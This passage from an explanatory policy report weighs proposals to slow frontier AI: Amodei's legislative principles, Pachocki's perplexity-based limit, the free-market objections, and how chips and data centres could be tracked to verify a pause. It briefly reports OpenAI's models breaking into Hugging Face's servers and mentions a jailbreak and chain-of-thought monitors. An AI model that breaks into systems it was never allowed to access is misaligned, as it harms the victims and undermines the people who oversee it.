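Critics of Amodei doubt that this is enough. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece on the conservative website Hot Air, alleges that Anthropic and the wider AI safety movement share funders, personal relationships and roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. On this view, compulsory inspection would put Amodei's associates in charge of his competitors. The piece is openly partisan, but it raises a conflict of interest that Anthropic's rule may not cover, because an evaluator could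 take no money from Anthropic and still rely on donors who hold its shares.

METR said in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. How much weight the charge deserves depends on who made those commitments and what they own. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published proposals asking developers to let evaluators interview staff privately and publish promptly, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. METR also keeps the embedded team's work from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. These measures protect an evaluator's findings and its host's secrets, but they don't settle who should choose and pay the evaluator.

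Governments could choose the evaluators instead, or pay them from a levy on all frontier companies. Amodei's legislative proposals would partly achieve this, since the law would license the outsiders who test models.

### The five principles and the waiting period

Amodei's second essay asks for legislation because a single company that ignores voluntary rules could endanger everyone. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out his five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

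- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors.
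- Regulators could block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

States could still pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the federal rules could still face lawsuits. Amodei prefers limits on capability to caps on compute, but he doesn't say what the limits should be and would let a qualified agency set them.

Voluntary inspection carries no penalty, and the legislation would add one. Embedded evaluators make violations more likely to be caught, but they can't fine a company or halt a training run.

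The waiting period is the most specific of the five proposals. Amodei compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. During the wait, people would study the new model while older models kept helping with research. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version for any new model that advances the frontier, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

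Anthropic's recent training schedule suggests how much the longer wait might matter. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. Under a 90-day wait, Anthropic could not have used the July model to help develop its successors until October, when it had trained two more. Under the 14-day rule, it could have done so by mid-August at the latest.

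But a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none of which counted as "much more capable". To prevent this, regulators would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed a wait. They would also need to know what each model was doing inside the company. An embedded evaluator could find this out from the staff and the company's records.

### Pachocki's common limit

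In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit on how good models become, and on what they must achieve in safety before going past it. One possible condition is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out for signs of bad behaviour. He fears that as soon as 2027, AI could find many improvements to pre-training faster than researchers can learn to monitor the resulting models.

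The limit would rest partly on a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose a test text has *n* tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on up to *pₙ*. The cross-entropy loss *L* is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

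*L* = −(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*

Perplexity = *e*ᴸ

If a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the loss is about 1.04 and the perplexity about 2.8. This is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Better predictions lower both numbers.

OpenAI publishes the loss as "log-perplexity", measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft has since tested one of its models on the same sample with OpenAI's permission. The last column below assumes natural logarithms, as in the formula, so the loss would be in nats per token.

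| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki argues that these differences, though they look small, go with large changes in what models can do. On the same assumption, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%. He does not know what abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Exame (2026) points out that this range is an extrapolation, not his proposed limit.

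A limit on loss has a clear advantage over the compute limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues because better training methods would not weaken it. It would apply however the developer reached that loss.

Loss is much harder to compare between companies because they use different tokenisers, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, but one tokeniser splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. The first model's loss per token is 1.0 and the second's is 0.8. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests dividing by the number of bytes in the file instead, which removes this problem. Microsoft uses the same tokeniser as OpenAI, so it didn't need to do this.

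Companies would also need a common test text. A model trained mostly on code will do better on OpenAI's sample than an equally capable model trained mostly on prose. OpenAI warns that the sample is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. Companies that saw the text in advance could also train on it and score well without building a better model. An independent body could keep the text secret and run the tests, but it would need access to every company's unreleased models.

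Even a perfect comparison would not measure the improvements developers make after pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and was far more capable. A company could therefore stop at the agreed loss and keep improving its model through post-training.

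Amodei's preferred limits on capability would catch those gains, because they depend on what the finished model can do. But models quickly outgrow the tests, so regulators would have to keep writing new ones. Pachocki himself wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he has not said what the first limit should be or when it should start. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he doesn't say who would verify that a company had met the safety condition.

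### What outsiders could confirm in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work in August and September 2026, and Anthropic paused some of its work in August. Neither company had permanent inspectors in place to check that the pauses were real. METR's embedded team did not arrive at Anthropic until October, and OpenAI did not promise to admit evaluators until mid-September.

OpenAI also decided in September not to release the successor to its GPT-6 Astra model after the new model did worse in safety tests, according to Exame, which cites the Wall Street Journal. As with any release delay, outsiders could confirm only that the product had not appeared. By November, OpenAI's perplexity graph included GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model, so withholding the release had not kept the company from having more capable models in-house.

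Anthropic's delay is even harder to confirm. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it might grow. Outsiders cannot distinguish a run postponed until January from one Anthropic had always planned for January. METR's team could compare the claim with planning documents and ask the staff. Anthropic was more cautious with investors. In its share prospectus, which Mowshowitz quotes, the company wrote that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

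Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker. Outsiders can check that pause too, but Anthropic had already trained three unreleased models by October.

The best evidence of what inspectors can learn comes from a separate METR investigation, which began before the embedded team arrived. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing researchers, and published its findings on 5 November. It compared the test scores of Anthropic's models over time, including the three unreleased ones, and estimated that since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in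 2027* that someone who saw only the released models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump.

The investigation also tested one of Anthropic's claims. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one, and in August the company said its models had not reached it. After reading her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought they probably had. This is some evidence that METR will contradict its host, though critics who think Anthropic profits from alarm about AI may not be persuaded.

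Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

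Even with this access, METR could measure Anthropic's pace only roughly. Its best estimate was that progress had doubled in speed, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. If Anthropic cut its pace by a quarter, from 2 times the old rate to 1.5, the new rate would still be within that range. An inspector could confirm that a particular training run had not started, but would struggle to tell whether the company as a whole had slowed as much as it promised.

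## The case for leaving the pace to the market

On the free-market view, each company should decide how fast to develop AI and should answer to customers, investors and the courts for the results. Supporters made many of their arguments in the spring of 2023, in reply to the Future of Life Institute's open letter. They argued that nobody knows the right speed, that existing law can deal with harm as it appears, and that a moratorium wouldn't work. In 2026 they have put more weight on the money that unsafe products cost their makers, and on the danger of giving any office the power to stop AI work.

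This line of argument continued after the break-in at Hugging Face. Reason, a libertarian magazine that published one of the 2023 replies, has since returned to the subject with new writers. Its *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warning Amodei about the "realpolitik of global technological control". Thierer co-wrote another of the 2023 replies. Huddleston (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in September in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* that there are better answers to the risks than shutting down innovation.

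Those who would leave the pace to the market are arguing against much public opinion. *Half the public wants to pause AI* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports a poll of more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries. In every country, more people wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI than to continue it. In the United States, 48% favoured a pause.

### Nobody knows the right speed

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could run an economy well, because millions of people each hold a small part of the necessary knowledge. Prices let them act on what others know without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and people everywhere use less of it, though few know why. By the same reasoning, the right speed for AI depends on what thousands of firms could do with a better model and on what might go wrong in each case, and no regulator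 could gather all of that information.

Ibrahim questions whether regulators would measure catastrophic risk well when AI companies struggle to do it themselves. The Cato Institute's *The AI Future* argues that developers release and revise their tools faster than any committee can follow.

If nobody can work out the right speed in advance, people have to find it by trial and error. Bailey (2023) makes this argument central to his reply to the open letter, *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* Under the letter's proposal, developers would have to be confident that a powerful system would be safe before they built it, which he thinks would take nearly perfect foresight. He lists predicted disasters that never happened, such as famines killing hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026)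 cites a more recent case from 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director and the company held back the full version of GPT-2, which now looks primitive, for fear of fake news and spam.

R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, the 2023 reply that Thierer co-wrote, proposes that courts and agencies deal with actual problems as they arise. They already have civil rights law, consumer protection law and the power to recall defective products. Thierer calls this general approach "permissionless innovation". R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* explains it as letting experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete threat in the near term.

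The economist John Cochrane compared AI with early aircraft in a 2026 Cato Institute podcast. Flying was dangerous at first, and people fixed the problems as they found them, without a regulator instructing Orville Wright. Cochrane also thinks people overlook the damage that excessive caution does. He blames vague fears for holding back nuclear power for a generation, which left the world with more expensive electricity and a worse climate problem. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* likens a pause on AI to a pause on electricity in 1880, because so many other advances would depend on AI.

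But people can learn from an error only if they survive it. After an early plane crash, other engineers could study the wreckage. Bailey himself quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI released weaker models first to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations. The strategy is sensible, but Altman's reason for it implies that such situations may arise.

A good safety record is also weak evidence against a rare disaster. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each new frontier model has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. There would still be an 82% chance that the first 20 models caused none, so 20 safe releases would barely distinguish this risk from no risk. Bailey's list of failed predictions has a similar weakness, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. The list does show that alarmed experts can be badly wrong.

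Hayek's argument about prices gives this side only limited support, because prices leave out externalities. The price of an AI subscription covers chips and electricity but not any risk to people who never bought one. And if neither regulators nor companies can measure the danger, there is no particular reason to think the companies are developing AI at the right speed.

Trial and error has worked tolerably well so far. Everyone survived one such error, the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused some of its work within weeks. People disagree about whether the next errors will also be survivable.

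### What customers and courts can punish

David Sacks was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He answered Amodei's September essay a day after it appeared. "People may be surprised by my response: go ahead," he wrote in a post quoted by the conservative website Townhall (2026). He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow it by slowing down themselves. He added that he couldn't see what they saw in their laboratories, and would support them if their unreleased models were frightening enough.

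Sacks objected to what the companies wanted in return for slowing down. He told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would override product liability. He also told them to stop treating METR as independent and to stop asking for its evaluators to police competitors that weren't at the frontier. He said it would look like blackmail if they made their preferred rules a condition of slowing down.

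He thinks the companies have selfish reasons to be careful. A company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous claims, and customers don't want a model that does things nobody authorised. After Hugging Face, it was "simply good business" to give up some power for reliability.

Altman partly agreed. He wrote the same day that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting (The Indian Express, *Should frontier AI development slow down?*). Others in the free-market camp also accept voluntary restraint. In September, six AI and chip companies signed a non-binding safety commitment at the White House. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) called it in many ways a positive step.

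Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that European law already relies on liability in the way Sacks recommends. From 9 December 2026, the EU treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove the maker was careless.

Supporters of a halt reply that no company could pay for a catastrophe. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* traces the problem to limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The state grants this protection on the assumption that somebody can compensate the victims, such as through insurance or a compensation fund. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, which would be the most its shareholders could lose.

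Product liability and customer pressure also apply mainly to what a company sells. No customer was using OpenAI's models when they broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face hadn't bought anything, though it could still sue for negligence. But if the worst danger comes from models that companies use internally to build new models, it may arise before customers have a product to reject.

Slowing down may also cost a company that does it alone far more than Sacks suggests. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade and can't cancel about 80% of it. It would have to pay more than $400 billion even if it slowed down and earned less.

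Sacks also told the two companies that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Yet he says the law shouldn't be changed to allow such an agreement between two dominant competitors. If each company decides separately, each has the reason to race described in the two-firm example, unless it believes that racing is bad for it whatever its rival does.

James Pethokoukis, a writer who favours faster economic growth, argued in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026) that Anthropic's Mythos model had changed the politics of AI but not which policy was right. However, he wrote in *FP Week in Review 43* that he doesn't expect profit-seeking companies to slow down unless the government takes the lead. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies will sometimes stop for their own reasons, but those pauses were short and both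 companies went on to build stronger models.

### The danger of an office that can stop AI

Supporters of the market also fear what officials would do with the power to stop AI work. *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI*, published in the Washington Examiner on 1 June 2026, praised Trump for declining to sign an order on frontier AI and warned against a federal checkpoint for developers. The same month, his administration took Anthropic's Claude Fable out of use until the company fixed a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *AI 173*, written a week into the halt, calls this condition impossible to meet, because a model that is good at writing secure code can also attack insecure code, and Anthropic could remove one skill only by badly damaging the other.

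Officials might also use safety tests to control what models tell people. Cochrane expects that a regulator would begin a safety review by asking the model who won the 2020 election. The Blaze worries that an international body would impose limits on speech that the US Constitution forbids. According to Reason, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security slow or shut down AI systems that the government considers powerful. Reason also doubts that a federal agency could stay neutral, because the president now has so much influence over agencies.

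Another worry is regulatory capture. Cochrane points to banking, where bankers know more than their regulators and tend to request rules that help banks. Townhall's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can afford audits and lawyers that a new competitor can't. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), smaller firms similarly complain that a freeze would lock in the leaders' advantage.

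These are serious objections, but if governments stay out, a few companies still hold a great deal of power. Sacks himself says there are two companies at the frontier. Karpf thinks a handful of unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors is likely to produce the worst outcomes. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* argues that companies profiting from AI shouldn't be the only ones deciding how much risk everyone else accepts. People can vote out a government that abuses its powers, but they have no say in what OpenAI builds if they have never bought anything from it.

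The halt in June also shows that officials can stop an AI product without a licensing agency. In September, Trump rejected calls for regulation and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* reports. That leaves the power with one person. Civitas Institute, drawing on an opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, argues that public anxiety doesn't entitle a president to control AI without Congress. Critics who agree have some reason to want a law, because it could require officials to give reasons, limit how long an order lasts and let companies appeal, though it could also make halts more common.

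### Why a moratorium might fail

John Villasenor, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the fullest version of this argument in *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, published by Brookings in 2023. He accepted that companies and universities may choose their own pace, but objected to a moratorium imposed by the US government.

He doubted that a government-ordered pause would be legal. No federal or state body had clear authority to order one, and he saw a good but untested argument that the First Amendment protects the right to train a model on lawfully obtained data. Anthropic and OpenAI obeyed the government's orders blocking releases in 2026, but that doesn't settle whether the orders were lawful, and an order not to release a model is different from an order not to train one.

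He also thought that nobody could write a good definition of the forbidden work. Any limit on size would leave loopholes, and new methods might produce powerful AI from smaller systems or less training. The smaller final training run for GPT-5 has since strengthened this objection.

Enforcement would depend on companies reporting on themselves, because the government lacked the staff and equipment to check. Villasenor wrote that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. Data and computing power are easy to get and have many uses, unlike uranium and centrifuges, which are scarce and have few. But computing power is easy to get only in small amounts, so his warning applies well to experiments and much less to the largest training runs.

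After six months, some people would want to extend the moratorium and others to end or rewrite it, and meanwhile companies couldn't plan their hiring or investment. Scher and colleagues avoid a fixed date by tying the end of their halt to progress in controlling AI, but people could argue just as long about whether researchers had made enough progress.

Finally, an American moratorium wouldn't bind anyone abroad. R Street's 2023 reply noted that the Soviet Union joined a treaty against biological weapons and then raced to develop them. In August 2026, Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* made a similar argument about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. There were five recognised nuclear states when it was ratified, and four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since. Free Beacon credits American military guarantees more than the treaty with stopping other countries from doing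 so. It also argues that a pause would come too late to prevent some dangers, because hackers have already used a freely downloadable model against Taiwanese government websites.

Nuclear weapons have spread less than people once feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Of the four that got them most recently, three never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before it tested a weapon. The treaty helped hold the number to nine, though it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to American security guarantees. An AI treaty might have less room for error, because one secret project could matter more than one extra nuclear state. A pause can't recall models that people have already downloaded, but it could delay more capable ones.

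The free-market case is strongest when it combines this argument with the one about power. Villasenor assumed that the government would never raid companies suspected of unauthorised training. The chip registers, on-site inspectors and informers in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would address much of his objection about detection, but they are also the powers that worry people who distrust the state. A moratorium might have to be so strict to succeed that it would be hard to live under. How hard depends on what has to stop, since counting the largest chip clusters would affect few people, while policing research would affect many thousands.

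### Harm to people outside the market

Most free-market economists accept some reasons for government intervention. Cochrane says anyone who wants a regulation should document a market failure, show how the regulation would fix it, and consider how regulators might fail. Mani Basharzad, in FEE's *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026), agrees that a market failure can justify government action, but asks where the failure in AI is.

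Both were answering a public letter that dwelt on job losses, and an old principle supports them on that subject. A weaver who loses customers to a mill with power looms has no claim against its owner, because he never had a right to their business. Hugging Face, however, had a right to keep intruders out of its servers, so the break-in is much closer to the kind of failure they ask to see. Still, one incident doesn't show that a pause is the right remedy.

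Market liberals have long disagreed about how early the state may act to prevent such harm. Hayek, who is often quoted against planning, wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* that banning certain poisons, or requiring precautions in their use, was compatible with competition. Murray Rothbard, a stricter libertarian, wanted the law to wait until someone had violated another person's rights or was plainly about to. On his view, a small chance of a future disaster would not justify state action.

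In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that almost everything people do puts somebody in slight danger, so forbidding all risk would leave nobody free to act. But he didn't think people should be able to impose any risk they liked and pay for the damage later, because some harms frighten everyone who might suffer them, and no payment can compensate a person for being killed. He concluded that a community may forbid some risky acts but owes compensation to people whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. On this reasoning, a government could stop a sufficiently dangerous training run but might owe the company compensation.

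Some free-market writers have proposed narrower rules. Townhall's *The real AI risk isn't regulation* (2026) proposes overseeing only the few frontier systems that could threaten national security and leaving ordinary commercial AI alone. After the midterm elections, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw an opening for light federal regulation, because the new Congress wants strict rules and any bill has to survive Trump's veto. Neither calls for a pause. The argument from third-party harm would justify a pause only if frontier training in general seriously endangers bystanders, which most free-market writers doubt.

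## Whether the chips and data centres could be found

Researchers who plan how to verify a pause usually start with hardware. Anyone can copy software or an idea for a better training method and leave little trace. But frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, and a site that runs them all at once uses as much electricity as a town. If inspectors knew where nearly all the chips were, they would know where a large training run could take place.

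### How large a site would be

Suppose a training run uses 10²⁶ FLOP, at least twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, and lasts 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) without a break. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose also that each one delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of an Nvidia H100's top speed in a common kind of training arithmetic.

Chips needed = 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000

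Counting its share of the servers, network and cooling, each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so the site would need roughly 45 megawatts.

Different assumptions change the answer a good deal. A developer willing to wait a year could manage with about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues assume a faster working speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second for each H100, which would bring the 90-day run down to about 13,000 chips and 18 megawatts. The size of the run matters even more:

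| Training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit in the draft treaty | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

A 45-megawatt site is hard to hide. A run at the treaty's limit would fit into a corner of an ordinary data centre.

### Few companies can make the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the points where a few suppliers control the trade. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

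Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate of tens of thousands of data centres worldwide, of which only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. They also expect developers to get better at spreading one training run across several sites, so an inspector looking for a single huge building might miss it.

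If inspectors counted the chips leaving every factory and the chips arriving at registered sites, a gap between the totals would suggest that some had been diverted. A country might try to make its own chips in secret, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory capable of making frontier AI chips is too large and complex to hide today.

This would account only for new chips. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips that already exist, and inspectors would have to find those wherever they are now.

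### Ten ways of checking

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and groups them by how much cooperation each requires. A government can use the first five in the table without another country's consent. The three kinds of inspection need the other country to grant access, and the last two need chip makers to change their products. The final column gives the position in late 2026.

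| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Large data centres and chip factories | Small or disguised sites | Yes |
| Energy monitoring | Sites that use unusual amounts of power | Small sites, or disguised power use | Yes, but only for rough estimates |
| Customs records | Sudden rises in chip imports | Chips made locally, and older chips | Yes, for other sensitive goods |
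| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Purchases through front companies | Yes, for financial crime |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and projects | Small, closely guarded projects | Yes, mainly in other industries |
| Data centre inspections | The number and type of chips at a known site | Sites nobody has declared | The technology exists, but not the agreement |
| Chip factory inspections | How many chips a factory makes | Chips it made earlier | The technology exists, but not the agreement |
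| AI developer inspections | What staff are working on | Developers nobody has declared | On a small scale, as at Anthropic |
| Chip location tracking | Roughly where a chip is | Older chips, and chips someone has tampered with | Early commercial versions |
| Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses of a chip | Older chips, and chips someone has tampered with | Still needs research |

### Looking from a distance

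Governments have long monitored each other from a distance. The first nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on this alone for verification, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), so states may accept satellites more readily than inspectors.

In a satellite image, a data centre differs from other large buildings by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The 45-megawatt site in the example is well above this threshold, the 11-megawatt one-year version is barely above it, and both smaller runs in the table are below it. Infrared images can help because computers give off a lot of heat, even inside a building that looks like something else. But ordinary cloud data centres also have cooling equipment and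 give off heat, so somebody still has to find out what is inside.

Power records can be used to estimate the maximum number of chips a site can run. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, a site that receives 14 megawatts can run at most 10,000. Wasil and colleagues warn that such estimates are coarse and may reveal only large violations. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that a meter outside the operator's control can detect some kinds of training, but someone must first know which building to fit it to.

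Purchase records can help find hidden data centres. Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests searching the public statements and private documents of the companies that supply them. The United States already does something similar for weapons through its Blue Lantern programme. The State Department checks buyers before it licenses a sale, and can check after delivery that the goods are where they should be.

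People who work at a secret site can report things that no satellite would detect. Wasil and colleagues take the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward scheme as a model. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in a 2016 settlement after three whistleblowers revealed that it had misused customers' money, and the three later received $83 million in rewards. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Senate has passed a bill that would offer people who expose chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the fines, but the House had yet to vote on it. Rewards are less likely to work against a government that controls its employees' phones and travel. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, which would need that government's consent.

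Koopmanschap and Barten describe the best test so far of what outsiders can find, a search by Epoch AI. Using permits, company documents and satellite images, Epoch AI identified sites that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips. It linked 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to a particular company. A government would probably do better on both counts, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and has no power to demand records. But Epoch AI's search was easier in one respect, because most of the companies it traced were not hiding.

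That leaves about 4.5 million chips. Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million of them to China without naming the owners, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Even 300,000 chips as fast as those in the example could do nine runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, if somebody could gather and power them.

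### Registers and inspections

Under an agreement, each country would declare its AI data centres and the chips in them. Scher and Thiergart propose that owners report every chip and its location to a register, and update it whenever they sell or move a chip. Inspectors would then visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips.

Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of chips. If 5% of the chips listed at a site were missing, an inspector who checked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.95. Cameras would monitor the chips between visits so that nobody could remove them and return them just before an inspection. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this monitoring with existing technology, and point to similar monitoring under nuclear treaties. In 2024 they knew of no central register of AI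 chips.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a record of everyone who handles a chip between the factory and the data centre. It would also require sellers to check who their customers are, as banks already do to prevent money laundering. These measures would make it harder for a buyer to order chips for one site and secretly send them to another.

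Checking declared chips does not reveal undeclared ones. Factory records would largely solve this problem for new chips. To find undeclared chips in the existing stock, inspectors would have to compare declarations with old sales records, follow up tips and visit suspicious buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitoring declared sites could work even if every other check failed, because inspectors could have the power cut off. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail, particularly if better training methods reduce the number of chips a violator needs.

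Inspections also require a government to let foreigners into some of its most valuable buildings. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into fewer, larger data centres, as the draft treaty would, so that inspectors need access to fewer buildings.

### Chips that report their own location

Inspectors would need to make fewer visits if a chip's location could be verified remotely. The usual design measures how long the chip takes to reply to a message from a server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow network can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. An inspector could use several servers in different places to work out roughly which region the chip was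 in.

All this depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could use another machine to answer from the approved location. Scher and Thiergart doubted that the keys in 2024's chips would be safe from a well-resourced government that possessed the chips. They thought that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop, and more than another year to make up a large part of the world's stock. A tamper-proof device that technicians could attach to existing chips might be ready sooner. Either way, each country would worry that the other had built in a secret weakness.

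Nvidia already sells chips that work with a basic form of location tracking. Its Fleet Intelligence software runs on the customer's servers and sends data to a service that Nvidia operates. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported before the launch that the software would estimate location from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to use it, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that this limited its value against smugglers.

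On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the software covered more than 100,000 data centre chips. That is about 0.5% of Epoch AI's total for frontier chips from all makers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not given a start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it has not said how it will penalise customers who refuse.

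Location checks exist, but mostly for customers willing to cooperate. A treaty would need checks that work against a government that wanted to cheat, and it is hard to imagine China accepting a system in which an American company runs the servers.

### Chips that have already gone missing

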